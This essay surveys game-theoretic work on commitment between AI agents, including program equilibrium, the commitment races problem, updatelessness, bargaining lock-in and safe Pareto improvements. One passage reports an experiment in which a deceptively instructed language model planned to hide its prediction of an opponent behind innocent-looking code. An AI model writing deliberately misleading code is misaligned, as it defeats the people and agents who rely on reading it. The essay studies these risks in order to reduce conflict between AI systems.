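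Cooperation appeared suddenly as transparency increased. At a caution level of 0.8, every equilibrium was mutual defection when transparency was 0.47, but at 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium existed and every simulated population reached it. At a caution level of 0.5, the transparency threshold was 0.14 when the signal reflected how programs behave and 0.07 when it reflected how similar their code looks. Programs that required certainty cooperated only at full transparency.

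With full transparency, every simulated population of the eight programs ended up cooperating, though mutual defection remained an equilibrium. With a set of ten programs, 97.5% of populations reached full cooperation. This is encouraging for the Prisoner's Dilemma, where both players do better under mutual cooperation than under mutual defection. The simulations did not include Chicken, where greater transparency adds the outcome in which both drivers get 3 but does not remove the outcomes that each driver would like to force on the other.

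Language models make it easier to predict what a program will do when nobody has proved how it behaves. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave models 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, averaging 76 lines of code, and asked whether each would always cooperate with a cooperative partner over ten rounds. The best model still answered 84% correctly after the researchers replaced the names in the code with meaningless strings. Models did worse on strategies that randomise.

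Copies of one model, Kimi K2, then wrote programs to play each other over ten rounds. Before writing each new program, each copy saw its opponent's previous one. Some copies were told simply to maximise their score, some to do so cooperatively, and some to use deception where it helped. The programs inspected their opponents' code most in the first round and much less afterwards. From the second round on, about 90% of the new programs reacted in some way to the opponent's previous one. The copies mostly adjusted between rounds, when they could rewrite their code, so their programs worked more like short-lived commitments than like the fixed programs in Tennenholtz's model.

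Deception gave no consistent advantage. Deceptive copies exploited cooperative ones, but only moderately. In a simulation of which types would spread, both cooperative and deceptive populations were stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In a game about collecting coins on a grid, copies that maximised their own score took over. One deceptive copy planned to hide its prediction of the opponent's next move behind code that looked like a simple rule, so a readable program may still be hard to interpret correctly.

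In a separate test, DeepSeek-V3 was asked to write programs that would cooperate with opponents whose code resembled theirs. Two independently written programs played 20 rounds in each of ten runs, and 85.5% of all moves were cooperative. After a round in which both had cooperated, programs cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases. The programs didn't need identical texts, a requirement that makes Tennenholtz's construction brittle. But the instructions suggested starting cooperatively, and the programs could respond to earlier moves, so reading code was not the only possible cause of the cooperation. Newer models read code far better, but some will also be better at writing misleading code.

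### When both sides attach conditions but the conditions clash

*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) uses strategies written in plain English instead of code. One player, the dictator, has 60 units of money and either splits them equally with a passive recipient or keeps everything. Each strategy is a short document that describes how its author would decide as dictator, and a language model reads both players' documents and applies the dictator's. Each of nine strategies played dictator against all nine, including itself, which produced 81 decisions. Two other models, given the same documents, matched 79 and 78 of those decisions.

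Each additional unit adds less to a player's payoff, so two players who share with each other get 6.87 each over both roles, while two who take from each other get 4.11. Always sharing and always taking were both weakly dominated: for each, some other strategy never did worse against any opponent and did better against at least one. Mirror, the strategy with the highest total, shares with a recipient exactly when that recipient would share with it. Matcher has the same kind of advantage over Always firm in the Chicken table.

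Mirror also brings back the problem of two players who copy each other. When Mirror meets itself, the documents are consistent with both players sharing and with both taking. The language model chose sharing, but Glass notes that this choice reflects the interpreter, not the strategies. A different interpreter could choose taking, and if the two players used different interpreters, their results might contradict each other.

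Conditional cooperators can also clash over how to treat third parties. A strategy called Cooperation Coalition takes from anyone who shares with exploiters, including the strategy that always shares. Another, Chivalry, treats each recipient as that recipient would treat someone who always shares, so it takes from Cooperation Coalition. Cooperation Coalition also takes from Chivalry. Both strategies share with Mirror and with copies of themselves, and both take from the strategy that always takes. Yet each gets 4.11 from their encounter, when both could have had 6.87.

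Glass simulated populations in which successful strategies spread, starting from 2,000 random mixtures of strategies. About 80% ended up with Cooperation Coalition among the survivors and almost no unconditional sharers. In the other 20%, Chivalry survived and protected the unconditional sharers. The share of each strategy in the starting mixture largely determined which of the two survived. Both kinds of population were almost equally well off.

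A dictator who punishes by taking also earns more in that round, whereas a driver in Chicken who punishes by standing firm may crash. Clashing conditions therefore do more harm in Chicken, and the success of conditional strategies in the dictator game is weaker evidence about contests in which punishment hurts both sides.

### Revealing private information on conditions

So far, both players have known each other's payoffs. Players who don't may stand firm because each misjudges how much the other minds a crash. *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013) extends the folk theorem to players with private information. Conditional commitments can sustain the feasible outcomes that give each player at least what it can secure and give nobody a reason to misreport what they know. The last requirement rules out some deals that would benefit both sides. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved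 that when a buyer and a seller each privately know what an item is worth to them, they generally can't arrange to trade in every case where both could gain, unless someone else subsidises them.

Agents that can prove things about themselves might avoid this limit by revealing their information. In the house sale, suppose the seller would accept as little as $14,000 and the buyer would pay up to $20,000. If the seller proves this minimum to the buyer, the buyer can commit to paying no more than $14,000. The seller's program could instead reveal the minimum only to a buyer's program that would reveal its maximum in return and split the difference. They would then trade at $17,000, and the seller's minimum would stay hidden from a buyer's program with other terms.

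DiGiovanni and Clifton show that such conditional disclosure enlarges the set of outcomes that players can sustain. In some of their examples, players reach an efficient outcome only if they can attach conditions to what they reveal. The benefit depends on whether each program can check both the other's information and what the other would do with it. A larger set of outcomes also gives the players more to disagree about. The buyer's program might offer to reveal its maximum only to sellers who accept a third of the gain, while the seller's program offers to reveal its own information only to buyers who accept half. Neither program would then reveal anything, and the two would have to bargain without that information.

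## The argument that advanced agents would rush to commit

In the game of Chicken, a driver who learns that the other driver has thrown out the steering wheel does best to yield, so knowing what the other side has done can be a handicap. In *The "Commitment Races" problem* (2019), the AI safety researcher Kokotajlo applied this idea to AI systems that can rewrite themselves. He argued that such systems might bind themselves as early as they could, before thinking carefully about whom they would meet, and end up in conflicts that none of them wanted. He called his claims "vaguely stated and weakly held", but by September 2020 he ranked the problem among the most important things to think about.

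The argument has four steps:

1. An agent that looks only to consequences yields to any commitment it has learned of, if resisting would cost it more.
2. Who yields depends on what each side has learned or worked out by the time it chooses, not on the clock.
3. Each agent therefore gains by binding itself before it thinks hard about the others.
4. Commitments made that early tend to be poor ones, and some of them will be incompatible.

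### Predicting instead of watching

Kokotajlo uses "consequentialists" to mean agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and ignore how their options came about. He calls them cowards because they give in to credible threats, even those made out of malice, and bullies because they will threaten anyone they expect to give in. Reputation usually restrains them. A child who hands over lunch money today can expect the bully back tomorrow, so the child has a reason to refuse. But in some dealings the stakes may be too high, or the effect on reputation too small, for reputation to restrain them.

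In most commitment models, the follower observes something the leader has done, such as building a factory or posting a price. An agent that can predict its opponent can respond to a commitment without observing it. Suppose one driver's program always stands firm, and the other's runs a copy of its opponent and picks the best response. The copy stands firm, so the second program yields, and the first driver gets 4 while the second gets 1. It doesn't matter which program was written first or whether the two have exchanged messages. The program that always stands firm leads because its choice doesn't depend on anything it could learn about the other.

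Kokotajlo uses "first" and "later" to mean earlier and later in each agent's own learning. An agent yields to the commitments it already knows about when it makes its own choice, whether it saw them, simulated them or inferred them from general principles. Even a rough guess that most opponents will demand 60% of a pie can lead an agent to demand less.

Treating prediction as a substitute for observation has a formal basis. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) models agents that, like DupocBot, look for proofs about each other's source code, so each responds to a choice it has deduced without observing it.

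### Why haste pays, and what it costs

An example with invented numbers shows why an agent might rush to commit. Two agents will divide a pie, and each either commits in haste or thinks first. If both think first, they split the pie equally. If only one commits in haste, it demands 0.7 of the pie, and the other learns of the demand and accepts 0.3. If both commit in haste, their demands clash with probability k, in which case both get nothing. Otherwise each gets half on average.

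An agent facing a hasty opponent gets (1 − k)/2 by being hasty and 0.3 by thinking. If k is below 40%, haste is the best choice whatever the other agent does, although both would do better by thinking. At k = 30%, each ends up with 0.35 instead of 0.5. Above 40% the game becomes Chicken. If both agents randomise, each is hasty with probability 0.4/k, and they clash in 0.16/k of plays. That is 16% if two hasty demands always clash, but nearly 40% if k is only just above the threshold. In this range, agents that are more confident their hasty demands will be compatible are hasty more often, and so clash more often.

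Kokotajlo compares the race to commit to the centipede game, in which two players take turns and a pot grows each time nobody claims it. Both gain if they let it grow, but each does better by claiming it just before the other would, so a first player who reasons back from the last turn claims it at once. By committing early, agents give up knowledge instead of money.

His example of the resulting disaster is a war between two AI systems that disagree about fairness. Both think briefly about game theory and then rewrite themselves to punish bullies heavily. One counts as bullying any demand above the Nash bargaining solution, the split that maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope to get. They go to war when they meet years later.

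The two standards can give very similar splits. Suppose agent A values a share of the pie at its size and agent B values a share at the square root of its size, so each extra slice is worth less to B than the last. The Nash solution gives A 66.7% of the pie, and Kalai–Smorodinsky gives A 61.8%. If A demands its Nash share and B demands its Kalai–Smorodinsky share, their claims add up to 104.9%, and they go to war over about a twentieth of the pie.

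To the objection that clever agents would foresee this and commit to something better, Kokotajlo replies that they would face pressure to commit early before they had become clever enough, at least in the ways that matter. Another objection is that threats and destructive fights are fairly rare among people. He replies that people can't make a lifelong commitment at will, whereas an AI system could alter its code. Some AI systems might also be harder to retaliate against, and might not care much about reputation if they don't expect to live among other powerful agents that would exploit weakness. A third objection is that any system foolish enough to fall for "commit now, before the others do" would fall for many other silly arguments for haste and be harmless. Kokotajlo hopes so but wouldn't count on it.

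### Refusing unfair demands some of the time

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky rejects the first step. He thinks a sensible agent refuses to yield to a committed opponent often enough that the opponent doesn't gain by committing.

Suppose one side demands a share d of a pie, and the other can accept the rest or leave both with nothing. An agent that considers half fair accepts a demand above half with a probability slightly below 0.5/d. A demand of 0.8 therefore succeeds slightly less than 62.5% of the time and earns slightly less than half the pie on average, so the demander would have done better to ask for half.

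| Share demanded | Accepted with probability just under | Demander earns just under | Refuser earns about | Chance of no deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% (always accepted) | 0.50 (exactly) | 0.50 | 0% |
| 0.6 | 83% | 0.50 | 0.33 | 17% |
| 0.8 | 62.5% | 0.50 | 0.125 | 37.5% |
| 0.9 | 56% | 0.50 | 0.06 | 44% |

The refuser destroys no more of the pie than it needs to. A simpler rule is to accept with a probability equal to the share on offer. Demanding half is still the most profitable choice under that rule, but the refuser accepts a demand for 0.8 of the pie only 20% of the time, so it earns 0.04 on average instead of 0.125.

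An agent with this policy isn't a consequentialist in Kokotajlo's sense. Once the other side has demanded 0.8, accepting 0.2 for certain is better than a 62.5% chance of it, but the agent still sometimes refuses, to remove the incentive for such demands. So the proposal shows how some agents could escape the race, but not that people will build such agents. Standard theories of rational choice recommend the best response to whatever the other side has done, and a system designed to follow them would accept the 0.2.

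### When the two sides disagree about what is fair

The refuser needs a standard of fairness, and the other side may honestly hold a different one. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, uses four rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma to show how the two sides might still reach a deal. Each player gets 12 if both always cooperate and 8 if both always defect. If one player defects once and the other always cooperates, the defector gets 14 and the cooperator gets 9. Yudkowsky would refuse the 9, even though the alternative is 8, because an agent known to accept it would never get a better offer.

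The other player may sincerely believe that the fair outcome is 11 for Yudkowsky's agent and 13 for itself. Accepting that outcome would reward anybody who develops a convenient idea of fairness. But the agent can accept 10 for itself and 11 for the other player. The other player then gets less than the 12 it would have had by sharing the agent's standard, and the agent gets less than the 11 it would have had under the other player's standard. Each player can keep a list of such compromises, with each compromise worse for both players than the one before, and they settle on the best one on both lists.

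A reader of the post suggested a less wasteful rule, under which each player gets what the other considers its fair share. In the example they would get 11 and 12 instead of 10 and 11. But under this rule a player's claim doesn't affect its own payoff, so the player loses nothing by exaggerating. Yudkowsky's version needs some waste to discourage exaggeration.

Refusing at random also reduces conflict over bargaining solutions. Suppose A demands 66.7% and B, which thinks A deserves 61.8%, accepts with a probability just under 92.7%. A then earns slightly less than 61.8% on average, and the chance of no deal is a little over 7%. This works only if B has committed to refusing some of the time rather than to punishing heavily, and an agent that committed in haste may have chosen heavy punishment.

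### Demanders that refusal can't influence

The probability of refusal deters only demanders who take it into account. Some may have fixed their demand without considering how anyone would respond, like a rock with "0.8 for me" painted on it. Refusing such a demand lowers the refuser's payoff by 0.075 on average and doesn't change the demand.

The policy therefore does better than always accepting only if a large enough share s of demanders would adjust to it. Suppose those who adjust ask for 0.8 from an agent that always accepts and for half from one that sometimes refuses, while the rest ask for 0.8 from both. Always accepting earns 0.2. The policy earns 0.5s + 0.125(1 − s), which is more when s exceeds 20%. For any unfair demand, the policy does better if the share of demanders who would adjust is larger than the share of the pie offered to the agent. This favours the refuser, especially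 against the greediest demands, because refusing them gives up little.

The demander can do the same calculation about refusers. Because the policy leaves it with almost half, even a few opponents who accept anything can make a large demand profitable. If 10% of opponents always accept, the others must accept a demand for 0.8 less than 58% of the time to deter it, and if half always accept, less than 25% of the time. If more than 62.5% always accept, the demand is profitable even if everyone else always refuses. One participant in the discussion of Yudkowsky's post made the point without numbers, saying that the penalty must be steep enough to outweigh the gains from a few pushovers.

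A stubborn demander can also use the refuser's method. It could commit to punishing anyone who thinks the demander's fair share is below 0.8, hoping that others will adopt its standard. Each side then tries to shape the other's behaviour, and the outcome depends on which side each expects to adapt. Refusers have one advantage, since every refusal makes bullying less profitable and so helps other potential victims, but it isn't clear that this is enough to decide the outcome.

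### Committing before looking

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) disputes the inference that agents able to predict each other would rush to commit. ("ASI" is artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than people.) It argues that an agent can think for as long as it likes, provided that it commits before it simulates the other side. On this account the agent has only two deadlines, neither of which would force a rash decision: the moment it reads the other's commitment, and the distant point when its own reasoning becomes too complex for anyone else to simulate.

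Two agents that commit without looking may still make clashing demands, so each commitment includes a measured punishment. In the post's example, each side commits to 51% of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, plus another half point of the other's share for every point its own share falls below 51%. They start with 50% each and cut each other to 49%. Both are now two points short, so each loses another point, which leaves both three points short, and so on until each has 47% and 6% of the pie has been destroyed.

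Without the extra half-point, an agent could demand 70% at no risk. If the other side wanted only 30%, the agent would get its 70%. Otherwise it would still get 49%, as much as it would have got from a modest demand. The reader's amendment to Yudkowsky's rule has the same weakness.

The method handles small overlaps well but large ones badly. If each side demands a share D above one half and punishes in the same way, each keeps 2 − 3D. Demands of 60% leave them with 20% each, and demands of two-thirds leave nothing. Harsher punishment also leaves each side with less. If each destroyed 0.9 points instead of half a point for every point of shortfall, two demands for 51% would leave 31% each. The post relies on superintelligent agents to guess each other's demands closely, which is easier when both see an obvious equal split than in cases like the one with two bargaining solutions.

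The post's writer later described a possibly fatal flaw in the argument. An agent could add an exception to its commitment, under which it yields to any agent that became a rock with an ultimatum before realising that anyone would make this exception. The exception could not have influenced the agents it covers, so adding it saves the agent from pointless fights without encouraging new ultimatums. But if many agents add it, the way to win is to commit to a large demand before thinking about how others will respond, which is the advantage of haste that the post set out to deny.

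In the terms used above, the agent has found demanders for whom s is zero, so its best response is to yield. One reply in the discussion is that refusing punishes the decision to become a rock rather than the rock itself. If unfair bargainers routinely turned themselves into rocks and hid their origins, others would come to suspect every rock and refuse them all. The writer of the reply thought this might work better than the original argument but was less sure that races would end fairly. The reply holds only if an opponent's policy can influence even an agent too simple to simulate that opponent. The pie scheme still limits the damage when two demands overlap slightly.

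Thinking first and looking later is also difficult in practice. Kokotajlo includes thinking about game theory, and about what other programs would do, in what an agent must ration before committing. An agent that reasons long enough about bargaining in general will form accurate expectations about particular opponents, whether it wants to or not. The 2025 post's writer also came to see this accidental knowledge as a weak point. An agent can leave a message unread more easily than it can avoid reaching a conclusion.

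### Deciding before the information arrives

An agent might avoid the problem by never reconsidering its plans. An updateless agent follows the plan that looked best from its starting beliefs, even after it learns more. The standard example involves a fair coin and somebody who can predict the agent's behaviour. On heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100. On tails, it pays the agent $1,000, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, planning to pay on heads is worth $450 on average. After seeing heads, an ordinary agent keeps its $100, so the predictor would have paid it nothing on tails. An updateless agent pays the $100 without needing any device to bind it.

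An updateless agent might seem to have no reason to race to commit. In any situation, it can follow the plan it would have wanted beforehand, so it gets the benefit of an early commitment without hurrying. It also has no reason to avoid information, since it can decide in advance which facts will affect its actions. Yudkowsky defends updateless reasoning on these grounds.

The objection is that the outcome now depends entirely on the starting beliefs. In Chicken, let h be the probability an updateless driver initially gives to the other standing firm no matter what. It gives the remaining probability to the other predicting its plan and responding. Always standing firm is worth 4 − (4 + L)h. Yielding to anyone who stands firm is worth 1, because an opponent that predicts this plan will stand firm. So the driver plans to stand firm if h is below 3/(4 + L), which is 75% at L = 0 and 25% at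 L = 8.

Suppose that L = 8 and each of two updateless drivers starts with h at 10%. Each values standing firm at 2.8, so both stand firm and crash, even if they learn in time to avoid the crash that the other won't yield. More information doesn't help, because they follow plans that ignore it.

On this view, updatelessness makes the race to commit happen earlier, when the agent's starting beliefs become fixed. Kokotajlo argues that becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once, and that consequentialist agents have strong incentives to do it as soon as possible. A system that did so early in its development would always act on whatever it believed about its opponents at that time.

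Several compromises are possible, but each has a difficulty. An agent could ignore what it observes but respond to what it works out by reasoning. It would never have a reason to stop thinking, but it would yield to any opponent it predicted would stand firm. It could instead learn everything and decide afterwards which information to use. But if that decision depends on the information, an opponent can exploit it, and if it doesn't, the agent is updateless. More modestly, the agent could study bargaining in general and postpone thinking about particular adversaries until it has adopted a sound policy. This seems the most promising of the three, though the agent would have to judge which lines of thought are safe before following them.

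Optimists expect sufficiently intelligent agents to find a common solution and to know that the others have found it too. If they all reasoned alike, they could coordinate much as two copies of DupocBot do. But each agent can also use its intelligence to look for ways to get slightly more than its share, against opponents who are getting smarter at the same rate. Similarly, making a Go program stronger helps it beat humans but not a copy of itself.

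### What the formal models capture

Game theory gives solid support to parts of the argument, without assuming superintelligence. A follower that sees a commitment and yields to it is playing an ordinary best response. In the action commitment game, Ellingsen and Miettinen's bargaining model, and the race in Chicken, players also gain by binding themselves before they know what the other has done. In the race, extra rounds push the average payoff down to the follower's.

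All of these models, however, place both players on a shared timetable. Kokotajlo's agents each have their own timetable, and each might work out part of the other's reasoning while the other does the same. No model yet describes this race step by step, with a chance to commit after each stage of reasoning. In program equilibrium, a program either reaches a conclusion about its opponent or doesn't, and it makes no difference which program does so first. Some researchers have tried to model gradual reasoning with logical inductors, algorithms that assign probabilities to mathematical statements and improve them over time. So far this work has described the conflict between learning and holding firm more precisely but hasn't resolved it.

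The claim that early commitments are worse is also missing from the existing models. In the race model, a driver who commits in the first round knows the payoffs as well as one who waits until the last, and crashes happen because both drivers choose at the same moment, not because either has misjudged anything. In the example of hasty and thoughtful agents, the probability of a clash, k, was an assumption. A proper model would derive k from how long each agent had thought, and could then be used to predict how early the agents would commit. Kokotajlo expects them to weigh the advantage of moving early against the value of learning more and to commit too soon, though not at the first possible instant.

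Formal work on remedies is more developed. *Cooperative Oracles* (2017) turns Yudkowsky's bargaining idea into a general model in which each player has its own set of outcomes it considers fair. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies commitments that others can verify only after the fact, and uses them for safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to the way agents bargain that leave everyone better off however they would otherwise have bargained. Neither paper models when agents would choose to commit.

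## When incompatible commitments become permanent

Agents that commit hastily may make incompatible demands. In a 2026 research agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent conflict between powerful AIs, describes two AIs that each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a contested resource. Each can check the other's successor only after a delay, so both may commit before either sees what the other has done.

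Two sides are locked in only if their commitments cannot both be honoured, each side committed before it could see the other's commitment, and neither can drop its commitment without losing more than it would gain. A driver who sees the other throw out the steering wheel yields, so there is no lock-in. The house buyer isn't locked in either if the third party will cancel the bet for a modest sum, because he can pay it and drop his demand.

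### A crash and a stand-off

When two locked-in drivers crash, the damage happens at once, so a commitment that binds for ten seconds is as destructive as one that binds for ever, and only the size of L matters. In a stand-off such as a long strike, the prize is still there but loses value while both sides refuse to move, so the loss depends on how long the commitments last.

*Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014) models two bargainers whose commitments lapse at random. A bargainer whose commitment has lapsed can make a new one. In the only equilibrium in which behaviour depends just on who is currently committed, both begin with incompatible demands and reach a deal when one commitment lapses. This is a war of attrition, in which each side waits for the other to drop out.

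The following simplified calculation is not a published result, but it agrees with theirs. Suppose that each commitment lapses at a rate of x per year, so that it lasts 1/x years on average, and that the pie loses value at a rate of r per year. The stand-off ends when either commitment lapses, which happens at a rate of 2x. The share of the pie that survives is then, on average,

2x/(2x + r).

The two sides are alike, so each expects half of this, x/(2x + r). A bargainer whose commitment has lapsed can return to the stand-off by committing again, so it accepts no offer below that share, and the other side has no reason to offer more. The loser therefore gets x/(2x + r) of the remaining pie and the winner gets the rest. The table uses r = 5%.

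| Average life of a commitment | Average stand-off | Share of the pie that survives | Winner's and loser's shares of what is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year (x = 1) | 6 months | 98% | 51% and 49% |
| 10 years (x = 0.1) | 5 years | 80% | 60% and 40% |
| 100 years (x = 0.01) | 50 years | 29% | 86% and 14% |

Long-lived commitments thus destroy more of the surplus and divide the rest less equally. Both sides still make them because committing gives a bargainer the same payoff as giving in at once if the other side commits, and a higher payoff if the other side turns out to be flexible.

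Active fighting lowers each side's expected share further. If each side also loses 1% of the pie for every year of the stand-off, its expected share falls from 49% to 48% when commitments last a year, and from 14% to zero when they last a century.

The surviving share depends only on the ratio of x to r, not on how fast the agents bargain. Two agents that exchange a million offers a second still lose 71% of the pie if their commitments last a century on average. Speed helps only if it also shortens the commitments, as it does when they expire after a fixed number of rounds.

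Human commitments often lapse because the reasons for them fail. Miettinen and Vanberg give the example of a country that enters climate talks insisting that each nation's effort should be proportional to its net emissions per person. If new evidence shows its emissions are much higher than expected, its negotiators can reconsider. A program keeps following a rule after the reason for it fails, unless somebody has written in an exception for that case. Software commitments could therefore have a much lower x than human ones, even though software is much faster.

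### When backing down costs more after a bigger demand

In Ellingsen and Miettinen's model, commitments lapse at the same rate however much a bargainer demands. In *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, Dutta (2023) instead lets players choose whether to back down, with a penalty that grows with the amount they concede. Voters might punish a politician for retreating, union members might dismiss their negotiator, or a person might lose face.

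In each round, both players announce demands. If the demands add up to more than the pie, each player either sticks to its demand or accepts what the other's demand leaves. A player that accepts loses k times the overlap between the demands. If both stick, they announce new demands in the next round, with no penalty for asking for less than before. Dutta explains that an audience notices an open retreat more easily than a softer position in a later round. In talks over Canadian Arctic waters between 1985 and 1988, a public claim to sovereignty left Canada little room to compromise. Its negotiators later got round this by avoiding the subject of sovereignty.

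In this model's equilibria, nobody backs down openly. A player who was going to back down could have demanded the smaller amount from the start and avoided the loss from backing down. So in each round, either the demands add up to exactly the whole pie or both players stick to their demands.

Bargainers who know each other well may be able to avoid any plan if both would do better under another plan they would be willing to follow. Dutta proves that such bargainers agree at once. With equal patience and equal costs k, each gets between k/(1 + 2k) and (1 + k)/(1 + 2k) of the pie, which is between 33% and 67% at k = 1 and between 48% and 52% at k = 10. If both costs are very high, a player whose cost is twice the other's gets two-thirds.

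Strangers may get stuck for a while. Dutta gives a condition on how many rounds of deadlock an equilibrium can contain when demands may depend on the date but not on what anybody demanded earlier. If the players are equally patient and have equal costs, and the rounds are short, the condition works out at a longest delay of about

ln(1 + k/2)/r

years, where ln is the natural logarithm. At r = 5%, this is 8 years for k = 1 and 36 years for k = 10, by which time the pie has shrunk to 67% and 17% of its original value. The length of a round drops out, because faster agents just go through more rounds of the same stand-off.

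High concession costs therefore leave familiar bargainers little to argue about, but let strangers hold out for longer. If conceding is impossible, it is an equilibrium for both players to demand the whole pie for ever.

### Release clauses

After making incompatible commitments, both sides would usually be glad to release each other. According to Chlaß and Miettinen, models in which players can revoke their commitments at a known cost typically predict efficient deals, with commitment affecting only who gets more. Players risk an impasse when revoking is impossible or too costly. It might seem that every commitment should include a clause that cancels it if the other side has made an incompatible one.

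The Center on Long-Term Risk explains why agents may not want such a clause. If one AI will drop its demand for 60% when it meets an incompatible commitment, the other can exploit this by committing to a high demand that it will not drop. Each may therefore prefer a commitment it cannot drop.

In Chicken, a release clause can still prevent a crash if at least one driver's commitment includes it. Suppose each driver can commit to standing firm, either unconditionally or with a clause that makes the driver yield if the other has also committed. If both include the clause, both yield and get 3. If only one does, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 4. If neither does, they crash. The choice between the two commitments therefore has the same payoffs as ordinary Chicken, with including the clause equivalent to yielding. These calculations, too, are unpublished.

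The clause undoes the harm done by the race to commit, though the conflict remains. In the randomising equilibrium, each driver expects a payoff of 2 at L = 0 and 2.8 at L = 8, the same as if commitment were impossible. Without the clause, each would expect only about 1 after many rounds.

The wording of the clause matters in two ways:

- It must apply only to commitments that the other driver made before seeing this one. Otherwise the other driver can wait, see the clause, commit unconditionally and collect 4. The drivers therefore need a trustworthy record of who knew what and when.
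- It must specify what happens after the release. If the drivers merely go back to playing ordinary Chicken, the clause is no better than not committing. At L = 0 and with one round, each expects 1.33 and they crash 47% of the time, as in the original race.

Drivers could also negotiate after both have committed. Suppose they can usually agree in time on a contract that makes both yield, but one attempt in ten fails and they crash. At L = 8, a clash is then worth 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 8 = 1.9 to each driver on average. That is more than the 1 a driver gets by yielding, so both always commit. They do better than in the many-round race, where each gets 1, but worse than if nobody could commit, where each would get 2.8. They also crash 10% of the time, compared with 1% if nobody could commit. If negotiations never failed, both would always commit and get 3.

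Renegotiation therefore helps most when it is either very reliable or unexpected. Unexpected renegotiation saves drivers who committed after weighing the full risk of a crash. Drivers who expect renegotiation are more willing to commit, and they crash when it fails.

### Making conflict cheaper without changing the bargaining

Two countries about to go to war over a territory could instead hold a lottery that gives each country the territory with the probability that it would have won the war. Neither has to give up its claim or agree on what is fair, and both avoid the destruction. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) uses this example to illustrate a safe Pareto improvement, which must leave all the agents at least as well off however they would otherwise have bargained.

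An ordinary compromise doesn't have this property. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) describes someone deciding whether Alice and Bob should play Chicken or receive $5 each. The better choice depends on how they would have played. If both expect to win at Chicken, neither will accept a coin toss to decide who yields, and each has reason to claim they expect to win even if they don't.

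In the many-round race in Chicken with L = 8, the drivers crash one time in seven, and each expects a payoff of 1. Suppose they agree to replace the crash with a simulated one in which they lose nothing, but keep bargaining as though they would lose 8. They still clash one time in seven, but each now expects 2.14. If they instead respond to the actual loss of zero, the race becomes the one with L = 0. Clashes then rise to 60% of plays, and each driver's expected payoff falls back to 1.

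The agents must therefore have a reason to keep bargaining as before. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) propose that players send representatives and instruct them to value outcomes differently from the players themselves. A driver's representative could treat the simulated crash as real. The Center on Long-Term Risk discusses a related device called a surrogate goal. An agent that others might threaten also comes to care about something harmless, and becomes as likely to give in to threats against that as to threats against what it originally cared about. A threatener then has reason to choose the harmless target, and less is lost if it carries out the threat.

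### Keeping the stakes real

Another approach changes the actual payoffs in a way that preserves every player's incentives. In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) let the players first play a game with tokens, such as words written on slips of paper. Before playing it, the players commit to what they will do and what they will pay each other for each combination of tokens.

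In one example, each driver loses 9 in a crash and gets 3 if both yield. If only one yields, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 5. The second driver can also concede completely, which gives the first driver 8 and the second nothing. The second driver would never do this voluntarily, but it produces the largest total, so the drivers can use it and divide that total. The token game then has the following payoffs.

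| Outcome | Original payoff to each driver | Payoff in the token game |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9 | −2 |
| Dares while the other yields | 5 | 5 |
| Yields while the other dares | 1 | 3 |
| Both yield | 3 | 4 |

Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. Adding a constant or multiplying by a positive number doesn't change which choice is better, so the drivers should play the token game as they would have played the original. Whatever they do, neither ends up worse off. They must still suffer when both dare, or daring would become too attractive. In this example, when both dare, they draw lots and really crash five times in twelve.

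Symmetrical Chicken has no such spare option, and payments between the drivers aren't enough. Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest that the drivers first sell an outsider a security, which is a financial contract. The drivers agree always to take an outcome with the highest total payoff, whatever the tokens show, and to pay the surplus to the security's holder. After the payments, each driver has exactly what the original game would have given for that combination of tokens.

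Suppose the drivers in the many-round race at L = 8 run the race with tokens and then both yield in reality, which earns them 6 in total. If the tokens crash, each driver must end up with −8, so the holder of the security receives 22. If one token driver beats the other, the drivers' total should be 5, so the holder receives 1. The tokens crash one time in seven, so the security is worth 22/7 + 6/7 = 4. If an outsider pays 4 for it and the drivers share the money, each expects 3 instead of 1. The drivers have no incentive to become more reckless, because a token crash still leaves each of them with −8, even though nobody really crashes.

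This scheme depends on several demanding conditions. Each driver must be able to pay 11 after a token crash, and Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that players have no budget limits. The outsider profits from crashes, so it must have no way to provoke one. The drivers must not bind themselves before the sale, since a reputation for recklessness would raise the price. They must also not learn the price before they play, because it would reveal how likely the outsider thinks a crash is. Two agents bargaining over a shipment could perhaps meet these conditions, but it is hard to imagine two states meeting them over a war.

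### Who would agree to join?

A change that would benefit both sides can still fail because one of them fears that accepting it will look weak. DiGiovanni and colleagues study this problem using programs that read each other's code. Each program has a default way of bargaining. If both programs allow renegotiation and their defaults lead to a wasteful outcome, each proposes a better one. If the proposals match, the programs carry out that outcome. Otherwise, they keep to their defaults.

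They prove that a player never loses by making its program willing to renegotiate, as long as the player is sure the other side won't punish that willingness. This assumption is plausible because the program behaves just like its default when the other side isn't willing to renegotiate. But an opponent that wanted to deter compromise could punish the willingness anyway.

The players may also disagree about which improvement to adopt. In one example, two AI assistants are arranging a meeting for two people. The first time slot is worth 3 to one person and 1 to the other, the second is the reverse, and the third is worth 1 to each. If each assistant insists on the slot its own person prefers, there is no meeting and both people get nothing. The third slot is an easy fallback because it gives each person only what they would have got by conceding.

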